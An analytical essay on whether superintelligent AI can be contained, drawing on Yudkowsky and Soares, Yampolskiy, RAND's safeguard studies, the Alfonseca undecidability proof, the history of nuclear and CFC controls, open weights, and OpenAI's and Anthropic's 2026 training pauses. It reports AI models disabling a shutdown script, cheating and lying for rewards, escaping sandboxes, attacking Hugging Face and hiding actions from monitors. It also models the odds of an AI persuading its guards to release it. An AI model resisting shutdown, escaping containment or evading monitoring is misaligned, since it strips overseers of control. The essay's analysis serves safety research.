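Proponents' argument that a superintelligent system would resist containment starts with how developers train AI systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody writes the system's goals into it. It may therefore acquire goals that merely coincided with high scores during training. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet food supplied scarce energy, and later invented sweeteners that supply none. Whatever its goals, the system could probably achieve more of them with more resources and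 fewer if someone switched it off, so it would probably have a reason to resist being switched off even if it hated no one.

Proponents of this argument think that people would lose a contest with a superintelligent system, though no one could say beforehand how. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against the best program can confidently predict defeat but cannot predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

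Proponents of this argument compare superintelligence to a space probe to support their claim that the first serious failure would be final. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as often as they like, but they cannot reach it after launch, and conditions in space differ from those in the test. Similarly, developers can study an AI system while it is too weak to escape, but they then have to hope that their methods still work on a system capable of escaping.

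Yudkowsky and Soares use reactor accidents, Chernobyl in particular, to identify what makes a process hard to control: speed, a narrow margin for error, self-amplification, and complications such as the build-up of xenon. They expect a superintelligence to have all of these features and also to actively search for a way out.

After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers added absorbers to the other reactors of the same type, changed the fuel and made the shutdown rods faster, and several of those reactors ran for decades more. The engineers could make these changes because they and nearly all of society survived the accident. Chernobyl therefore supports the second premise better than it supports the third, for which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison with space probes.

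### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that no method could control a superintelligent system, however much people learned about it. He distinguishes kinds of control by how much the system decides for itself. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under explicit control brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car might stop at a gym without any order because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from exercise. The car becomes safer as it relies more on its own judgement, but the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have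 both full safety and full control.

He adds that even literal obedience is impossible in general. A system that receives the order "Disobey!" breaks the order whether or not it obeys. But no person or machine can carry out a contradictory order. To contain a system, people need only a few particular orders to work, above all the order to stop.

He also argues, according to Mind Matters (2019), that people cannot consistently predict what a superintelligent system will do to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. A person who could always predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. The argument allows for statistical predictions that are better than chance.

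Containment may not require predicting exactly what a system will do, because a limit on its output can hold whatever it decides. A system that can answer only yes or no, however intelligent, conveys at most 20 bits of information in 20 answers, enough to pick out one message from about a million. This does not limit what people do with the answers, and they could cause great harm by acting on a single "yes" to the wrong question.

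### Do AI systems tend to resist?

Simple mathematics gives a reason to expect a system to resist being shut down. Suppose shutting it down leads to one outcome, while leaving it running lets it choose among nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one the system values most, it will prefer to keep running in nine cases out of ten. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a more general version for certain environments. The result treats all goals as equally likely and assumes the system plans perfectly. Training does not pick goals at random, and a system that cares only about finishing today's task might have little reason to resist being shut down tomorrow.

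Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have given mixed results. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that in 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model had also been instructed to finish the problems. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This suggests that the models were trying to complete the task and had no separate drive to survive.

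Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the evidence has become much more worrying. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

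Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the same attack acted of their own volition. The article, which claims no special knowledge of AI, accepts that the agents broke their instructions and covered up cheating. But a system can resist containment without volition in any deep sense. If a firewall keeps a system from a high score, training for high scores may teach the system to get past the firewall.

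The evidence so far supports this limited kind of resistance, in which a system works around whatever blocks its task. There is much weaker evidence for a general tendency to plan against the people in charge, and one of Anthropic's models stopped its own attack in 2026 after recognising that the target was real. Limited resistance already makes containment harder, since barriers block many tasks. It is not enough to show that a superintelligent system would turn on everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the theoretical argument about goals for that claim.

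### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Some barriers rest on mathematics or physics and may have no flaws for a superintelligent system to find. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND proposed a framework for identifying limits on any computer, however intelligent. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (Vermeer and Heitzenrater, 2025) builds on RAND's work by examining which limits could support practical defences. It considers three sources of such limits: the computation that problems require, the information an attacker can obtain, and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

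Encryption shows how the first two work. A common type of key has 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The best known general method for a quantum computer reduces the number of steps to about 3 × 10³⁸, which would still take about 11 trillion years at the same speed. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a superintelligent system might find one.

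A one-time pad keeps a message secret however intelligent the attacker is. The sender shifts each letter of the message by a random amount and never uses the same list of shifts again. Someone who intercepts five letters can turn them into "peace" with one list and "fight" with another. Both lists are equally likely, so the intercepted letters contain no information about which message is right.

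Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice and Bob exchanging a message that an AI adversary named AIvan is trying to read. When AIvan finds their stored keys, they move the keys offline. As AIvan's abilities grow, they add shielding against radio signals, then encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally a one-time pad. With each layer, AIvan needs more time and effort, and somebody is more likely to notice.

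Chaos similarly limits prediction, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. But a system that is far from omniscient can still be far more capable than the people guarding it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a commenter replied that machines could still influence many outcomes more subtly than people can.

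A confined system would find it easier to persuade the people who hold the keys than to break the encryption. In a series of role-playing experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and often talked volunteers into letting it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that operators can require several people to approve an action. If five people must agree, and the system has an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all five is one in 100,000.

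What matters then is whether failed attempts cost the system anything. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads people to shut the system down. The chance that it gets out before they do is

s/(s + d − sd).

If each escape attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting the system shut down, the system gets out about once in 5,000 cases. If an argument that persuades one guard would persuade all five, the chance of success per attempt is 10 per cent and the system gets out 69 per cent of the time. If failed attempts never lead to a shutdown, because nobody notices or nobody acts on the alarm, the system eventually gets out, however small its chance per attempt.

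*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that people have already defeated many of the safeguards that RAND recommends. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached machines with no internet connection at an Iranian nuclear plant. The post also expresses doubt that anyone could protect the world's weapons, water supplies, power stations and cars in this way, particularly if AI improved quickly. It still argues for trying, because defences at the target would also work against criminals, hostile states and AI systems that anyone can download.

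Yampolskiy himself accepts that intelligence has limits. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he lists physical limits on computers and notes that nobody can improve on perfect play in checkers, which researchers have solved. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that results from complexity theory mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem, so they reveal little about what a system could do in practice. This objection is fair for problems that are hard only in the worst case, but one-time pad encryption protects every message. However, it does not stop an attacker from reading Alice's message over her shoulder, so containment has to cover that route as well.

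Vermeer and Heitzenrater write that "perfect containment may never exist" and hope instead to deny, delay and expose harmful actions. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that barriers will have flaws, but disagree with them about whether a superintelligent system would find one slowly and visibly enough for people to respond.

### Slow diffusion and many chances to correct

Whether people can respond also depends on how much damage the first failure does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society is likely to have many chances to correct its mistakes. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products across the economy as separate stages. Adoption is slow because organisations, habits and laws have to change. Factories took decades to benefit fully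 from electricity because owners had to rearrange the whole building and the work in it, not just replace the steam engine.

They expect AI to spread even more slowly where errors could kill people. A system would have to work well in less important jobs before anyone let it run something important, so people could learn what to fix from failures that did limited harm. They also distinguish capability from power, because people decide what even a very capable system can control. People can use audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

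The 2026 break-ins fit part of this account. They were serious, but both companies regained control and changed their procedures afterwards, so those failures, at least, were not final. The break-ins also show a gap in the account, because the agents did their damage during tests inside the companies that made them, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption protects society from systems that depend on adoption, but a system that breaks into computers and copies itself would spread as worms do.

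AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that once a developer widely releases a system that matches human experts at most tasks, or someone steals it, its guardrails are "as good as gone". Vermeer's study of global shutdowns, discussed earlier, similarly concluded that existing tools were unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI once it had spread around the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares would also question how much people can learn from early failures. A weak system might behave well because it cannot gain anything by misbehaving, so its good behavior would be poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works best if AI passes through a long period in which its failures are serious enough to learn from but small enough to survive. The period since 2025 looks like this, but nobody knows how long it will last, and it would be short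 if AI began to improve itself quickly.

Slow change could also become irreversible without any dramatic failure. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux models which groups of people and AI systems have enough power to decide matters, and how the human share of that power might erode. People might then be unable to regain control because the AI systems would have to agree to give it back, because people had lost the necessary skills, or because removing AI from so many institutions would cost too much. This scenario doesn't require an AI system to escape, and it weakens the assumption that slow diffusion is safe. But people would have years to notice the change, so the scenario is poor support for the claim that everything depends on the first attempt.

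### The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) claim to have a mathematical proof that "total containment" is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running any program R on any input D would harm people.

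The proof shows that this procedure would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would always be wrong.

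The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that Harm exists and is right about every program and input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops and is harmless if T runs forever.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. Since no procedure can reveal this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

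To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any computer program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Deciding whether such a machine is harmful would then be at least as hard as deciding whether any given program is harmful, which no algorithm can do correctly in every case.

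### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose T is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that none exists, so nobody can say whether a HaltHarm program that runs T and then harms people would ever harm anyone. But anyone reading the program can see that it contains an instruction to harm people, and can refuse to run it.

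This refusal would not count as containment under the paper's definition, which requires the strategy to let every harmless program run. People who care mainly about safety can accept a one-sided procedure that runs a program only if it finds a proof of safety within a set time. Such a procedure always finishes, and it never approves a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm and its assumptions about the world are right. However, it blocks many harmless programs. The Linux operating system does something similar on a small scale by letting users load certain small programs into its core only if a checker can establish that they will finish and will use only permitted memory. This protection depends on the checker working correctly, and flaws in it have occasionally let harmful programs through.

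The theorem also does not rule out the analysis of particular programs. Researchers can settle many individual cases of an undecidable problem, though the difficulty grows quickly. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them all. When the paper appeared, the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that it was the best. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was, by ruling out every alternative among nearly 17 trillion possible machines. With six states, the answer depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

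Restricting the machine can also make a question decidable. An operator who cuts the power after an hour knows the program will stop by then and doesn't need to solve the halting problem. Any real computer has limited memory, so in principle someone could check all its possible states. For large computers this would take far too long, so the practical obstacle is complexity rather than undecidability.

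Alfonseca and colleagues recognise several of these limits. They write that no single algorithm can decide every case, and that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. The first version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), lacks that passage and describes "such containment" as impossible, where the published abstract has "total containment". Some press coverage missed the distinction between containment and total containment. Mind Matters (2022) quotes a ScienceAlert report that describes a program as "not containable" because nobody can be absolutely sure that it is harmless. Yampolskiy observes that the result covers only arbitrary programs.

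A small error rate provides limited reassurance because it is usually an average over many programs. A checker that is wrong about one program in a billion is excellent if programs arrive at random, but a superintelligent system that writes its own programs might look for one the checker gets wrong.

The paper also claims that people could not tell in general whether a machine is superintelligent. It cites Rice's theorem, which it describes as showing that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) is undecidable. A non-trivial property is one that some machines have and others lack. But the theorem only covers properties of what a program computes. Anyone can check whether a program is more than 100 lines long, even though that property is non-trivial. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that the theorem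 settles such questions about AI in general.

A better reason to doubt that verification will help is that a system simple enough to verify may not be worth building. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require a general program that takes in the state of the world. Existing verification methods work only on much narrower programs, such as train schedulers. This judgement about usefulness could be wrong if narrower systems did most of the valuable work. But nobody has yet defined harm precisely enough for a proof, so a developer who insisted on one would currently have to leave the most capable systems switched off.

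Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that no increase in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable, so a superintelligent system would face the same mathematical limits as its guards. It also could not be sure of predicting its own successors. The system would still have an advantage, because it would need only one harmful plan to get past the guards.

Refusing to run a system that nobody can verify protects the world only if every developer refuses. Andrea Miotti draws this conclusion in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He sees no technical way for people to stay in control of superintelligent systems and wants governments to ban their development. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that the same systems might produce vaccines or help prevent an asteroid strike. Those benefits are a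 reason to want superintelligence, but they don't affect whether people could control it.

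## Can the spread of a technology be halted once it has begun?

A ban on superintelligent systems would have to stop every developer, and developers learn from one another. If one laboratory shuts down its model, the methods are still in published papers and its rivals are still at work. Containing the technology therefore means changing what many people know, want and can afford, rather than reaching a running system's copies and the computers they run on. The technology spreads by imitation, because one group's success shows others that something is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. This can continue even if every resulting machine has a working off switch.

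### Why beginnings may be freer than continuations

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the German-born political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that anyone who acts starts a process among other people, who respond in ways the actor can neither foresee nor undo. She saw two partial remedies: forgiveness, which releases people from the consequences of what they did, and promises, which make a little of the future predictable. She also thought that modern science had begun to act into nature, starting processes there that would not have occurred without people. Forgiveness cannot stop a physical process such as a nuclear reaction, so promises, including treaties between states, are the more useful remedy for technology.

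Hans Jonas, a friend of Arendt's, applied a similar idea to technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought that technical developments gather momentum even when people start them for modest, short-term ends, so that people choose the first step freely but are forced into the later ones. Jonas concluded that people should be most careful at the beginning and should give a prediction of disaster more weight than an equally plausible hopeful one. How well his claim holds depends on the forces behind the momentum, such as money already spent, jobs and the fear of rivals, which differ a lot between technologies and can weaken.

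In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Because he doubted that forecasts would improve much, he advised choosing technologies in which mistakes are cheap to correct.

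Leaded petrol only partly fits this dilemma, because much of the knowledge about its harm was available at the start, when a ban would have cost little. Workers making the lead additive died in 1924, and doctors warned the US government the next year that exhaust fumes would poison the public. But the proof was not strong enough to overcome the commercial interest in selling leaded petrol, and sales resumed in 1926. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

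### Suleyman and Bostrom

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that societies have nearly always failed to contain useful technologies because demand grows, costs fall, and people copy and improve what they see. He defined containment as the ability to control or limit a technology at any stage and to shut it down if necessary. He thought AI and synthetic biology would be harder to contain than most earlier technologies because they improve quickly, have many uses, and give small groups great power. He still insisted that people must make containment possible. His proposed measures included safety research, audits, and using choke points, such as the few companies that make advanced chips, to gain time.

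The historical record probably overstates how often containment fails, because technologies that spread everywhere are easy to remember, while those that people abandoned early left few traces. The need for containment is a reason to attempt it, but not evidence that it will work.

Suleyman's main emphasis has since shifted from containing the spread of a technology, the main subject of his book, to containing the systems that one company builds. In November 2025, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, he announced that Microsoft would work towards a "humanist superintelligence", designed to stay within limits and serve people. Even if Microsoft succeeded, that would not contain the spread of the technology.

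The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns what happens if containment keeps failing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows how to put a ball back. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Suppose a million people had that ability and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

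1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. One way to leave it is surveillance thorough enough to prevent even a single use of a technology that could cause such devastation. Bostrom accepts that this surveillance could itself support a tyranny, and he does not claim that the hypothesis is true. The argument is strongest for technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, which nuclear weapons are not.

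### Nuclear weapons since Trinity

In the mid-1960s an interviewer asked J. Robert Oppenheimer about a proposal for talks on halting the spread of nuclear weapons. He answered that the proposal was twenty years too late and that the talks should have begun the day after Trinity.

Governments tried early to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer helped write an American plan for an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear materials, and the United States presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, eleven months after the Trinity test. The Soviet Union rejected it. Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943, with help from spies at Los Alamos, so even talks held the day after Trinity would have come after the spread had begun.

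In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the prospect of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By the end of 1964 five states had tested a nuclear bomb. Today there are nine nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea, the most recent, first tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

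The spread of nuclear weapons slowed greatly but did not stop, and secrecy was not the main reason it slowed. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. Building a bomb still requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, expensive plants to make and which inspectors can count and measure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many also had less reason to want their own because an ally protected them.

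Oppenheimer was right that the best moment to curb the spread of nuclear weapons had passed, but most of the success in doing so came after his remark. That success is limited, because nine states can still start a nuclear war.

### CFCs and encryption

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cutting production, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Fairly few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it.

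The ban on CFCs was still violated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the violation without the violators' cooperation because CFCs can be measured in the air.

Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. The United States classed such software as a munition and banned its export without a licence, but copies soon appeared abroad. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which people in other countries could buy and scan. The government relaxed the export rules in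 2000.

CFCs are easier to contain than the encryption program PGP because a country that wants CFCs has to keep a factory running, which inspectors can find and governments can close. PGP had to be written only once, and people could then copy it without a factory.

### Publishing a model's weights

An AI model's weights spread like the encryption program PGP. A company that keeps them on its own servers can restrict, correct or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone can download a complete copy, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had put them on a public file-sharing network, and they kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests.

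Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model. In 2023 Palisade Research removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's later models for less than $200. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication, the developer can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one. The remaining options are to limit the hardware that can run the model or to protect the people and systems it might be used against. Open weights also have advantages, since researchers can examine a model without its maker's permission and users do not depend on a few companies.

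How much time others have to prepare depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about a year in November 2024 and, using a different measure, at an average of about three months in October 2025. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic believed it was six to 12 months ahead of the large Chinese developers. Many of those developers publish weights, but they can hold back their best models, so the models that anyone can download may lag by more than six to 12 months.

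If the estimate is about right, an ability that first appears on a closely guarded American server could reach Chinese developers within a year, and everyone else once one of them publishes it. A limit that covers only the leading companies' own models would then protect the public for about that long.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox and that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

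OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws through which they could escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed.

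The repairs were probably not enough to establish safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

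Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

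| Company | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

None of these pauses stopped all research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale work and would extend the delay if its safety measures were still inadequate in January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments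 and did not promise to keep them permanently.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter of that name from employees of leading AI companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adopted it for a three-step plan. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could do on its own.

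In 2023 he saw little sense in calls for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers they feared. By 2026 he thought models had become a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. This forecast comes from one well-informed person with a commercial interest in how governments respond.

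*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a given level of capability without matching safeguards, though Diario TI reports that Amodei proposed no values for those levels.

The law would also impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop the next one, except in safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared the idea to a reactor's control rod. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If every generation depended on the newest model's help, waiting 60 to 90 days between generations would allow at most four to six a year, even if training took no time. But researchers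 could still use the previous model while they waited, so the rule would slow the feedback less than this limit suggests.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing between ten equally likely words has a perplexity of ten, and a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is hard to dispute but indirect, since it does not show what a model can do with tools or whether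 it will obey.

Some critics want far more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers even a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

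### Washington's response

President Trump rejected the September call for an AI slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) attributes his position in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* to the belief that AI leadership is central to the contest with China. Congress was divided, and Basu (2026) considered agreement on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

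On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that supports internal controls and outside auditors. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, attacked Amodei's second essay. According to OhmyNews, Sacks said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Small companies that adapt an open model would then have the same legal duties as Anthropic, and some might not survive. If this account of the lobbying is correct, it conflicts with Amodei's stated aim of regulating only the leading companies. Lawmakers could answer the objection by raising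 the threshold, without abandoning the law.

Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and noted that calls for restrictions were growing. So far, states have done most of the regulating, and Amodei wants any federal law to let them go further.

### Stopping one laboratory and stopping a race

The 2026 pauses show that a company can stop its most important work despite competition and start it again when it chooses, though it loses some ground to rivals. OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost", and Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

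Rivals limit what a pause by one company can achieve. If the leading developer stops while everyone else continues at the same speed, the date on which somebody first reaches a given level of capability moves back by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. With a lead of three months, a pause of six weeks delays that date by six weeks, but a pause of a year delays it by only three months, because the next developer gets there first. If all the American companies stopped together, the limit would be their lead over Chinese developers, which Anthropic estimates at six to 12 months.

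Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, no American company could gain that much time alone, and all of them together would gain a year at best unless Chinese developers also slowed down. This helps explain why he combines the plan with talks with China and with chip export controls, which would increase the American lead over China that a pause uses up.

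The assumption that rivals keep the same speed when the leader pauses is questionable. They may slow down, because followers copy leaders, or speed up if they see a chance to win. Google released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and OhmyNews suspects that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down because Google was catching up. The same article notes that Anthropic itself released a new model after his September essay.

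Amodei hopes that a leading company can draw the others into a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are workable and attract good staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead in this way, and that this encourages its rivals to race too. Both effects are plausible. Altman did promise to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by agreeing to wait.

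A longer pause would require each company to trust that the others had stopped too. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, and anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Embedded evaluators could check whether training had stopped at the companies that admit them. A pause that included China would also need evaluators, or some substitute, in Chinese laboratories.
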